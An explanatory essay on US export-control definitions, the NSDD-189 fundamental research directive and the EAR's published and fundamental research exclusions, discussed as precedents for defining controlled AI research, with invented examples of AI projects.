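# Export-Control Definitions and the Fundamental Research Exclusion as Precedents for Defining Controlled AI Research

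## What export controls on knowledge regulate

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or information leave the country or reach foreigners. Most concern objects such as machine tools, lasers and computer chips. Some also cover knowledge, meaning the designs, methods and instructions needed to make or run those objects. US regulators have therefore had to separate information that needs a licence from science that anyone may share. Their definitions are a precedent for people who now want to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) research.

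Suppose an engineer at a chip company in California wants to explain a controlled chip design to a foreign colleague. The company may need a licence first, even though nothing leaves the building. A professor across town who works out a theory relevant to the same kind of chip can publish it without a licence, even in a journal that engineers abroad read.

The reasons are in *Part 734*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules. A spoken exchange that gives controlled technology to a foreign person (broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee) is a "release". A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. The professor's paper falls under an exclusion, BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*,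 which takes such results out of the regulations when the researchers intend to publish them. The outcome does not depend on how useful the information is to a foreign chip maker, which might well find the paper more useful than the conversation.

### The regulations and their reach

Dual-use controls apply to items that have both civilian and military or security uses. In the United States, most of them are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS says their main purposes are to stem the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to limit the military and terrorism-support capability of certain countries. Other agencies run separate systems. The State Department licenses arms exports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactor equipment, and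 the Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear materials. The EAR do not apply to items that one of these agencies exclusively controls.

Under the EAR, an "item" can be a commodity, software or "technology". "Technology" is narrower here than in everyday speech and means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for certain related activities. BIS treats information that does not meet this definition as outside the EAR.

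Apart from the exclusions, BIS claims jurisdiction over all items in the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain US components or come from US technology. An item within that jurisdiction is "subject to the EAR". Most such items can still go to most places without permission. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations require one, and only a relatively small percentage of exports need an application.

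### The control list

The affirmative requirements begin with the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Part 738* divides into ten numbered categories, including electronics (3), computers (4), and telecommunications and information security (5). Each category has the same five groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

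An entry's number indicates what the entry controls and why. In 4E980, the 4 stands for computers, the E stands for technology, and the last three digits fall in a range that BIS reserves for crime control and short supply. Digits from 000 to 099 indicate national security, and those from 100 to 199 indicate missile technology. If several reasons apply, BIS numbers the entry by the highest-ranking one. An entry whose last three digits begin with 99, such as 2B991, is a control that the United States imposes alone.

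The heading of 4E980 covers technology for the "development", "production" or "use" of commodities controlled under 4A980, so the information entry depends on an equipment entry. An official who follows this pattern to decide what knowledge to control starts with a machine and asks what someone would have to know to build or operate it.

Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. BIS can also give an unlisted item a temporary number in the 0Y521 series while it decides whether to give the item its own entry.

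Finding the right entry is called list classification, which is distinct from security classification, the marking of government information as secret. Exporters normally do it themselves. According to BIS's *Part 732*, they have a right to ask the bureau for the answer and the bureau has a duty to give one, but an exporter who chooses the wrong entry still needs whatever licence the correct one requires. This work is routine for a company with a compliance department but a heavier burden for a researcher with a new method and no obvious entry to compare it with.

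### Where the entries come from: the Wassenaar Arrangement

Many US entries have counterparts in other countries because governments negotiate the lists together. The main forum for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and succeeded a Cold War body focused on East-West trade. Its *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. The states keep a munitions list and a dual-use list. The nine categories of the dual-use list correspond closely to categories 1 to 9 of the US dual-use list.

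An Experts Group discusses changes to the lists. The Plenary, which includes every participating state and normally meets each December, adopts them by consensus, so a single state can block an entry. The WTO describes Wassenaar decisions as "politically binding", which means that the governments have promised one another to follow them. An entry creates no legal duty for exporters in a state until that state writes it into its own law. Each government also decides for itself whether to allow a given sale.

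The European Union can take many months to add internationally agreed changes to its own control list. In September 2026, The Brussels Times reported that the European Commission was updating the EU list to match decisions that Wassenaar and two other groups had taken in 2025 (*EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). Regulation 2026/2288 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

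Consensus has also become harder to reach. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU updates dual-use control list*, writes that Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other EU states responded with national lists. "Block" is a little too strong, since Wassenaar did take some decisions in 2025. The European Commission (2025) says more mildly that Russia's behaviour has made agreement difficult. In both accounts, states that want a control now often adopt it without waiting for consensus. According to the University of Liège (2025), the EU's 2025 update included items that EU members endorsed but on which the international groups could not agree unanimously.

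### Licences and licence exceptions

A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the rules would otherwise prohibit. Whether an exporter needs one depends on five facts that BIS asks exporters to establish: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The Commerce Country Chart combines the first two facts in a table, with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An "X" in a cell means that an item controlled for that reason needs a licence for export to that country. In a worked example from BIS, an exporter wants to send Chad an item worth $10,000, classified under an invented entry, 2A000. The entry controls this item for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Nuclear nonproliferation controls apply only to a different item in the entry, so the exporter disregards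 the nuclear column. The chart shows an X for Chad under the relevant national-security column and none under anti-terrorism. Because one X is enough, the exporter needs a licence unless a licence exception applies.

BIS's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter checks the conditions and proceeds without applying. In the Chad example, the exception for shipments of limited value does not apply because the entry caps it at $5,000. The entry also allows an exception for shipments to a listed group of countries, but the exporter has to read its conditions before relying on it. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* lists others for temporary exports, for governments and for "technology and software under restriction".

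The recipient and use of an item matter even where the chart is blank. BIS prohibits dealings that breach a denial order (an order barring a named party from export dealings), exports to embargoed countries, and exports for certain end uses, such as weapons proliferation. These prohibitions apply to EAR99 items as well as listed ones, so the same unlisted item can need a licence for one customer but not for another. Licence exceptions generally do not overcome these prohibitions.

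### The order of questions

Howard University's *Export Controls Decision Tree* (2026) condenses BIS's official flow chart to a single page. It starts with whether an item is subject to the EAR, moves on to its ECCN and the Country Chart, and ends with licence exceptions and, if none fits, an application. That sequence suits a crate on a dock, where nobody doubts that an export is about to happen. With knowledge, the existence of an export is itself often in doubt, so it deserves a step of its own. For a piece of research the order is:

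1. Is the information outside the rules? Published information, the results of fundamental research intended for publication, the content of catalogue courses and the content of open patents generally are.
2. Does a control list entry cover it? If none does, it is EAR99, and only the restrictions on recipients, uses and embargoed countries remain.
3. Has someone released or exported it, or is someone about to?
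4. Does that transfer need a licence, given the reason for control, the country, the recipient and the use, and does a licence exception remove the need?

The professor can stop at the first question. But BIS cautions, for public information generally, that a US person must still check a separate prohibition on supporting weapons proliferation, which can apply even when the technology is public.

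The engineer has to continue to the third question, because the company keeps its design confidential, so no exclusion applies, and we assume that a list entry covers the design. The answer depends on the colleague's status. If the colleague is a US permanent resident, the conversation is not an export, because BIS does not count transfers of technology between people in the United States as exports unless the recipient is a foreign person. If the colleague is a foreign person, BIS looks to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The answer to the fourth question can therefore differ for two foreign colleagues in the same meeting, with a licence needed for one but not the other.

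In the following cases, BIS is concerned less with whether technology crosses a border than with whether a foreign person gains access to the knowledge. An engineer can export technology without leaving the room by sharing it with a foreign colleague. A company, however, may store unclassified technology on a server abroad without exporting it, provided that it uses end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not intentionally store the data in certain listed countries. Giving a foreign person in the United States a program's source code, which a programmer can read, can be a deemed export, but giving them only the object code, the compiled version that a machine runs, is not.

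### What AI policy might take from these rules

People who want to restrict AI capability research look to this system because limits on computing power would address only part of the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher argues that if governments controlled only computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. He cites an estimate that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher considers a cluster that size effectively undetectable. A government worried about such work would have to restrict the research as well as the hardware, so it would need to specify which research it meant.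 Scher deliberately leaves that question open. Controlled machine-learning research, meaning any AI research that a law or treaty would forbid, license or monitor because it advances capability, still needs a definition. Officials have spent decades drafting definitions of controlled knowledge for the EAR and dealing with the consequences.

The analogy is limited because export control licenses transfers and does not forbid anyone to do the research. The California engineer may design the chip, improve it and discuss every detail with American colleagues in the same office without needing a licence from BIS under the control list. The rules can make research harder by limiting who joins a project or sees its results, but a laboratory staffed entirely by US citizens could pursue the same work indefinitely and keep the results to itself. Export control therefore suits a policy of keeping a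 capability away from particular countries. It does much less for someone who thinks the capability would be dangerous in anybody's hands, including those of the laboratory that first develops it. The US government also has ways other than licences to control scientific knowledge. In a 1985 directive, NSDD-189, President Reagan chose security classification for federally funded fundamental research that needed control.

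## NSDD-189 and the choice between open and classified research

Under NSDD-189, federally funded fundamental research is normally either open or classified. Before President Reagan issued the directive in September 1985, scientists and defence officials had argued for nine years about whether to restrict some research without classifying it.

### From products to know-how

The argument began in 1976 with a report on exports of US technology by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, chaired the task force. According to *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982), the task force wanted to shift export controls toward design and manufacturing know-how and away from products, unless the products had direct military value. It also wanted the government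 to withhold technology that would give the receiving country a revolutionary advance, and to worry less about gradual advances.

Universities export few products but produce much know-how. In microelectronics, Wallerstein notes, physicists did basic research alongside engineers who worked out production "recipes". Congress adopted the Bucy approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which called for a list of militarily critical technologies. By 1982 the list ran to about 700 pages, and some affected exporters could not read all of it because part was secret.

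Officials then began to apply controls to unclassified science. In February 1980 they told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to a conference on bubble memory, a form of magnetic data storage. That December the head of a Pentagon programme on very-high-speed integrated circuits suggested that export rules might cover unclassified research data, and that only US citizens and immigrants should work on the projects. The presidents of five universities, including Stanford and MIT, replied that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify the whole programme. They thought this would defeat its own purpose, because most university scientists would rather change fields than work under such constraints.

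A year later the State Department asked four universities to limit a visit by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, to theoretical work and to keep him away from all Pentagon-funded research, classified or not. Stanford replied that it could not host him on those terms. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked talks at an engineering symposium in San Diego, giving many speakers less than ten days' notice. The meeting lost more than 150 of its 626 papers. Wallerstein cautions that he could not verify every event in detail, but he describes officials using licences, visas, contract terms and last-minute orders to restrict work that nobody had classified.

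Another Defense Science Board task force, under the former Pentagon research chief William Perry, proposed dividing the integrated-circuit work into four categories. Basic research would be free of controls. The EAR would cover research with commercial proprietary value. The State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), would cover dual-use research of distinct military sensitivity. The government would classify technology with only defence uses.

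### The Corson report and its grey area

In early 1982 the National Academies convened a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Corson later wrote that a January 1982 speech by Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, had set off the wider debate. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged US security. But among the serious cases the panel examined, officials could not document any that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm. The panel added that a lack of evidence did not mean the Soviets were not trying.

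The panel worried more about know-how than about papers. It reasoned that published results rarely have direct military uses, whereas manufacturing recipes can, and that people learn these recipes by working in a laboratory for a long time. It was therefore more concerned about a Soviet visitor who spent a year on a research team than about one who toured the building or read the team's articles.

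The panel concluded that the great majority of university research should be open and that the government should classify a small amount. Between them it left a narrow grey area. The panel opposed any restriction on access or communication unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It is advancing quickly, with little delay between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
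- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
- Nobody outside the United States could supply it, except friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel thought research on both monoclonal antibodies and aerodynamics should be open. Monoclonal antibody research was moving quickly, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military importance but was a mature field that changed slowly. The panel's clearest candidate for the grey area was one part of microelectronics.

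For grey-area work that did not warrant classification, the panel would accept two kinds of contract term. An agency could bar nationals of named countries from taking part directly in a project it funded, but not from university buildings or classes. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal, and would then have 60 days to seek changes, with no power to order them. The panel wanted agencies to keep a count of these restrictions. It advised against using the EAR or ITAR in the grey area at all, arguing that a contract at least warned researchers before they began.

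### The directive, clause by clause

The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is dated 21 September 1985. The White House (1985) announced it six days later, presenting it as an answer to fears that efforts to stop technology leaks would also stifle the exchange of basic science.

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product utilisation, whose results are ordinarily restricted for proprietary or national-security reasons. The definition depends on how researchers usually treat their results, regardless of how dangerous those results might be. For example,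 a university study of a laser with possible weapons uses can qualify, while a company's confidential design for a toaster does not.

Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". This creates a strong presumption in favour of openness but no absolute right to it, and the directive does not specify who decides what is possible.

When national security requires control, the mechanism is classification. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, and must periodically review its awards. Executive Order 12356, which the National Academies reprinted with the Corson report, set the standard for classification at the time. An official with the authority to classify had to find that the information fell into a listed category and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected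 to damage national security. The order prohibited the classification of basic scientific research information that was "not clearly related to the national security". Most universities would not do classified work, or would do it only off campus, so an agency that insisted on classification might have to find another researcher.

The last sentence of NSDD-189 bars any restriction on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The word "conduct" extends the protection beyond publication to matters such as who may work on a project.

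The directive cites the Corson report's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks, but it does not adopt the report's grey area. On its face, it also reverses the panel's choice of tools. The panel would have let agencies exclude certain nationals from an unclassified project by contract, and it wanted to keep export controls out of the grey area. Under the directive, an agency needed statutory authority for such a contract restriction, which export controls already had.

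The directive does not explain why it has no middle category, but the earlier debate suggests some reasons. The panel had conceded that nobody could specify grey-area research precisely. The university presidents had told the Pentagon that anything short of classification was unrealistic. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, gave a similar explanation in a *Physics Today* column, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985). He compared a workable middle way to Maxwell's demon, the imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. He wrote that no such mechanism could let knowledge flourish at home while keeping it from adversaries, and that the President had decided not to try to create one.

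### The exception for statutes

In his column in the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, Branscomb wrote that the scientific community had fought hard for the policy, and he credited the Pentagon as well as the Corson panel. He saw two ways around the directive. An agency could classify a project, which he thought clear and well understood, or it could apply the export-control statutes to unclassified information, which he called a more subtle "out" that "bears watching".

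*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more suspicious. It called the exception for statutes a loophole and pointed to the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum stressed that agencies could still control unclassified information under powers granted by Congress, but did not urge them to use those powers cautiously.

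The critics were right about the directive's text. It had to make some exception for statutes, because a presidential directive cannot repeal an act of Congress, but the export statutes it left in force were the ones officials had invoked against conferences and campuses. The directive's value therefore depended on the Commerce Department's regulations, which the department was then redrafting. The fundamental research exclusion now in the EAR answers much of the critics' objection, though it is a separate rule with its own conditions.

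Branscomb also thought that the directive covered, at least in principle, open, non-proprietary research in corporate laboratories. The text does cover "laboratories" as well as universities, but only their federally funded research.

### Reaffirmations and the JASON review

The directive outlasted the Cold War. On 1 November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it in a letter to Harold Brown, a co-chair of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It came under pressure in March 2002, when the Defense Department put out a draft regulation extending information controls to basic and applied research (Shea 2003, *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a report for the Congressional Research Service).

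The department later endorsed the directive in memoranda. One concerns contracted fundamental research and includes a copy of NSDD-189 as an attachment. The Association of American Universities (AAU) posted it as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. In 2010 Under Secretary Ashton Carter wrote that classification is "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security makes control necessary. His memorandum still allowed other restrictions that federal statutes, regulations or executive orders require.

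By 2019 the concern was China, and the National Science Foundation asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether some areas of fundamental research needed more control. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) recommended keeping the two-way split between open and classified research. The obvious candidate for a middle tier was Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), a label for material that is not secret but that agencies must still protect. President Bush had created it in 2008 to replace a jumble of informal markings, and President Obama tried to tidy it up in 2010. JASON counted 125 CUI categories, including "Pesticide Producer Survey" and "Railroad Safety Analysis Records". The official description of "Export Controlled Research" was little more than a description of research.

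JASON opposed using CUI to restrict areas of fundamental research and preferred to classify narrowly defined areas. After reviewing classified and open evidence, it saw a problem with foreign influence, but thought the remedy was to make researchers disclose their outside commitments and conflicts of interest. It also found that some university grants limited publication or foreign staff even though the work fell under NSDD-189, and that the EAR and ITAR themselves seemed to conflict with the directive's principles.

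### The research-security measures of 2026

Recent policy has mostly relied on disclosure and vetting. A January 2021 presidential memorandum on research security, NSPM-33 (White House, 2021), uses NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists disclosure rules, bans on joining certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes, and compulsory training among the requirements for federally funded research.

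The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, went further on 8 January 2026 with a memorandum on fundamental research security. According to the department's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*, the memorandum bars fundamental research awards to companies on the government's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It also sets up a shared store of risk reviews and calls for automated vetting and continuous monitoring where practical. *The Week of Jan 12, 2026*, from the American Institute of Physics newsletter FYI, adds that the department must spot-check every award that already has security conditions and at least a quarter of the rest each year. The funding ban also covers entities with a documented history of intellectual-property theft.

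In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) proposed similar steps for research funding across the government, including automated vetting of proposals and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities. That month the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran or risk losing federal funding, as FYI reported in *The Week of Aug 24, 2026*.

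The memorandum, as the department describes it, and the strategy's research-security chapter leave NSDD-189 unchanged. An under secretary could not amend a presidential directive in any case. The strategy builds on NSPM-33, stresses the need for an open research environment, and directs agencies to roll back over-classification. The announced measures concern who receives federal money and what foreign ties those recipients have. They do not create a class of unclassified results that a funded scientist may not publish.

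They can still affect how scientists work. An agency that makes a grant conditional on dropping a foreign collaborator is restricting the conduct of the research, and the directive requires a statute for that. Congress has supplied some of the authority. According to the AAU's summary, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 prohibits Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions. The "loophole" of 1985 has become an ordinary way to make research-security policy, and Congress has used it to create a partial middle category based on the research partner rather than the subject.

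### Why the directive misses most frontier AI research

NSDD-189 does not govern most frontier AI research, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for it themselves. Under the directive, agencies consider classification before an award and during periodic reviews, but a company that spends its own money never applies for an award. The directive also does not protect such a company from restrictions. If its researchers publish a new training method, they must rely on the export regulations' own exclusion, which does not depend on federal funding, and on the constitutional protection of speech. Research they keep confidential would probably not meet the directive's definition of fundamental research even if the government had paid for it.

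The Corson panel concentrated on government-supported research because it thought security concerns were most likely to arise there. That was a sensible assumption in 1982, when the leading example was a Pentagon programme on integrated circuits. It does not hold for AI, where the most capable systems come from private laboratories.

The directive applies to university groups with federal grants and would apply to a company that took federal money for open research. The August 2026 strategy calls for more public-private partnerships in early- and mid-stage AI development, so the directive could come to cover more work. The government would need another legal basis to control privately funded work. Congress has passed such laws before. Wallerstein describes the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about atomic energy secret from the moment of its creation, and the patent-secrecy law,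 under which the government issued 243 secrecy orders in fiscal year 1979. A comparable law for AI would have to define what it covers, which NSDD-189 never had to do because it leaves agencies to judge each project separately.

### Whether to keep the two-way split

Supporters of the split between open and classified research argue that openness produces security. The Corson panel called this "security by accomplishment" and gave the transistor as an example. Information about transistors circulated freely in the early 1950s, which stimulated the American electronics and computer industries and helped put them far ahead. The panel thought secrecy protects a discovery for only a limited time, because other scientists eventually make the same discovery, and knowing that something is possible may help them more than the design details would.

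The split also restrains the government. An official who wants control has to justify classification and accept that the university may refuse the work. A milder label is much easier to impose, and judging by JASON's count of CUI categories, such labels multiply quickly. This restraint seems to be the strongest argument for the split because it does not depend on who the adversary is.

The evidence about leaks is more dated. The Corson panel discounted the danger from open science partly because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and worked in secretive, compartmentalized groups, so new findings reached them slowly. JASON described China as a world leader in fields that include AI. Such a rival can use what American scientists publish faster, though it also needs it less.

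Critics can cite the directive itself, which warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. Fundamental research is hard to separate from development in a field where a laboratory result becomes a product within months. Classification also removes work from almost every campus, so an agency with a moderate concern must either overreact or do nothing. Some defence analysts would weigh openness and protection more evenly. Giordano and DiEuliis (2026), in *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, welcome the January memorandum for treating security and innovation as equal foundations of national defence.

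Restoring the Corson grey area would do less for AI than these criticisms might suggest. Frontier machine learning moves quickly, has both military and civilian uses, and relies on training recipes much as chip-making relies on production recipes. But much of it fails the requirement that only the United States or equally careful friendly countries could supply the technology, since China also has capable AI laboratories. An unpublished method held by a single American company is more likely to meet all four criteria. But if the company funded the work itself, the government has no contract in which to write the panel's restrictions.

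## Checking whether research is excluded as published or fundamental

NSDD-189 rarely protects research that AI companies pay for themselves, so they have to rely on the EAR's own exclusions. University researchers also have to rely on these exclusions when deciding whether they may share a result with a foreign colleague. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published information from the regulations, and section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Meeting either section is enough. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that meets neither is generally subject to the EAR, and the researcher then has to check whether a control list entry covers it.

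### Is the information already published?

The current text of section 734.7, eCFR's *Published*, covers unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". People can make it available in several ways, including:

- selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one
- placing it in a library that is open to the public
- distributing it without limit at a conference, meeting or trade show that the interested public can generally attend
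- posting it on a public website
- submitting a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

The last item lets a researcher send an unpublished paper to a foreign journal without a licence, even if the paper is about technology that would otherwise need one for every country except Canada. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to common questions, gives this example and also covers borderline kinds of publication. An invitation-only conference can count as open if the organisers choose attendees for their scientific competence and let them take notes, but not if they ban notes altogether. A doctoral thesis counts as published if readers can easily get it from the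 university library. Copyright does not count as a restriction on dissemination here.

BIS also used to apply a price test. Its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011) describes a consulting firm that sells manuals on chip-plant design for about $15,000 each, when a manual might cost $500 to publish. BIS concluded that the price made the manuals subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 no longer has a price limit for publications, although BIS still expects an open conference to charge a fee reasonably related to its costs.

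Posting technology on the internet is the easiest way to have it excluded as published. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, one commenter called this a loophole, since a website could be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for a posting to stay up. Another objected that a company could apparently remove controlled technology from the EAR just by publishing it. BIS (2016) kept the wording and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. A chip company may therefore need a licence to explain an unclassified design privately to one foreign engineer, but not to post it publicly online.

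Whoever posts the information must still have the right to publish it. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* gives a non-disclosure agreement as an example of what would prevent publication. BIS acknowledged that its definition does not address information posted by someone other than the rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws.

Section 734.7 has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do certain files for making firearms that a user could load straight into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

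### Is it a result of fundamental research?

Most research stays unpublished for months or years while people work on it, and Section 734.8 covers that period. BIS defines fundamental research much as NSDD-189 does, as work in science, engineering or mathematics that scientists normally publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted proprietary or national-security restrictions on the work.

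BIS treats results as "intended" for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction, which you can usually check by reading the contract. According to an older answer in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

A professor whose work qualifies as fundamental research does not need a licence to discuss unpublished results with a foreign graduate student or visiting scientist, or to send those results abroad. BIS presumes that research at an accredited US university is fundamental, but the presumption fails if the project does not meet the definition.

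Company research can qualify too. BIS explains that fundamental research is identified by the type of research, particularly the intent and freedom to publish it, wherever the work takes place. BIS does not fully explain why, but its answer on patents suggests a reason. Anyone can read a published patent and pass the information on, so BIS considers it impossible to restrict access through export controls. The same is true of a paper from a company laboratory, which a foreign reader can download as easily as one from a university.

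### Reviews that are allowed and vetoes that are not

Sponsors often want to see a paper before it is published. Whether this affects the exclusion depends on what the sponsor is allowed to do after reading it.

Research can still count as fundamental if a review solely to protect patent rights delays publication only temporarily. It can also still count if a sponsor reviews the paper solely to make sure it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. But if the sponsor will also consider whether to keep the new results as a trade secret, the research no longer counts as fundamental. BIS applies this rule even when the sponsor would need the researchers' voluntary cooperation to keep the secret.

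The same distinction applies inside a company. BIS gives the example of a corporate scientist who works on high-powered lasers and wants to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam. If the company's review allows it to withhold the results, they are subject to the EAR and the scientist may need a licence to share them. Once the company has cleared all the information for publication and the scientist intends to publish it, the two can discuss it freely, even before the paper appears.

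BIS is more lenient when the US government imposes the restriction. Suppose a Defense Department contract gives officials 90 days to review papers and lets them approve or reject foreign team members. The researchers can still share results under the exclusion if they comply with those controls. If they violate the controls, they may face penalties under the EAR as well as for breach of contract. Any specific information the government withholds from publication becomes subject to the EAR, but the project's other results do not.

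Researchers can also voluntarily submit their work for government review. The results still count as intended for publication when the researchers release them in line with the review and any resulting controls. An AI laboratory could therefore ask officials to review a sensitive paper and keep the exclusion for what it eventually publishes.

### Inputs, objects and changes of mind

The exclusion covers what comes out of fundamental research, but not controlled technology or software released to the researchers so that they can do the work. The University of Hawaii calls these "output data" and "input data", and warns that a sponsor's input data may be restricted to US persons even when foreign nationals may see the output.

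The exclusion never covers physical objects. BIS gives the example of a joint British and American university project on how Marburg virus spreads, with no restrictions on publication. The two teams can exchange methods and results freely, but they need a licence to send samples of the virus to Britain.

A result's status can also change. If a researcher, university or company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR from then on. Earlier exports of the information do not become violations, but future ones may need a licence. Conversely, a fundamental research result qualifies for the exclusion once every restriction on publishing it has expired or been lifted.

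BIS applies this rule even when an investigator removes a method from a paper because of security concerns. The method becomes subject to the EAR, but the rest of the paper does not.

### What the 2016 revision changed

BIS proposed new definitions in June 2015 and published the final ones a year later. They took effect on 1 September 2016. BIS did not intend to change the scope of the fundamental research exclusion, but the new wording is easier to apply to computing research.

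The draft used NSDD-189's definition, including its reference to "basic and applied research". Thirteen commenters generally preferred something simpler, and seven wanted to keep the directive's words. BIS chose a shorter version, reasoning that labels such as "basic" and "applied" would require more interpretation without changing the result. It says its definition has the same scope as the directive's. The shorter version is easier to apply to machine learning, because people can usually tell whether the inventors of a new training method are free to publish it, but few could say with confidence whether the method is basic research, applied research or development.

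BIS also added mathematics on the advice of one of its technical advisory committees. It added software after thirty-two commenters objected that the draft excluded only "technology" that arose from fundamental research. They argued, among other things, that researchers may write their findings in computer language as well as natural language. Without that change, the regulations might have covered the code released with an AI paper even when they excluded the paper itself.

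Some other revisions removed traps for researchers:

- BIS dropped a requirement that researchers be able to publish without delay, after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their content.
- It shortened a proposed note on inputs, which six commenters thought would arbitrarily narrow the conduct of fundamental research under NSDD-189.
- It stopped organising the provisions by type of institution. The old version had separate rules for universities, federal laboratories and companies, although company research could already qualify.

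One commenter raised the central issue of the 1985 settlement, arguing that the government could restrict research it funded only by classifying it. BIS replied that this was incorrect, because the EAR allow it to control unclassified technology for national security, foreign policy or other reasons. Government-funded research that does not meet the conditions of section 734.8 is subject to the EAR even if it is unclassified. BIS was openly stating the exception for statutes that had worried NSDD-189's critics. The exclusion protects most open research from these controls, but only while the researchers meet its conditions.

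### Why the arms-export rules are narrower

The State Department's ITAR have their own exclusion for information in the "public domain". Under the current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain*, the exclusion covers fundamental research only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company laboratory does not qualify even if it publishes freely.

The ITAR also makes publication harder. Information can become public through subscriptions, libraries and patents, but through conferences only if they take place in the United States. Other kinds of public release need the approval of the responsible government agency. A company that had developed AI software for a weapon on the US Munitions List could not end the controls on its technical data just by posting it online.

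Eleven commenters on the 2016 revision complained that the EAR and the ITAR had different standards for prepublication review, and asked that both use the EAR standard. BIS noted that the State Department was not publishing changes to its fundamental research text at that time and planned a second proposal. The ITAR still use the older definition of fundamental research.

University guidance sometimes merges the two systems. The University of Hawaii describes a single exclusion for work at accredited US institutions, and the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that the exclusion does not cover research outside the country. This caution is sensible for a campus office that handles both sets of rules, but the exclusion it describes is narrower than the one in the EAR. An AI company that relied on this guidance might wrongly conclude that none of its research could qualify.

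### Four AI projects

The following invented examples concern only whether information is outside the EAR. If it is subject to the EAR, the next step is to find out whether a control list entry covers it.

A university professor and three students, two of them foreign, develop a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) that trains language models with less computing power. Their grant has no publication restrictions, they use only public data and software, and they plan to post a preprint and code online.

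Everything the group intends to publish is outside the EAR from the start, so the foreign students can work on the method and see failed versions of it, and the professor can send a draft to a co-author abroad. Once the group posts the paper and code, these also count as published, whether or not a conference accepts the paper. They remain outside the EAR even if a foreign military laboratory downloads the optimiser the next day.

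Suppose the professor then finds settings that make the optimiser work much better, and decides to save them for a start-up. The settings are subject to the EAR from that decision on, but the paper and the original code are not.

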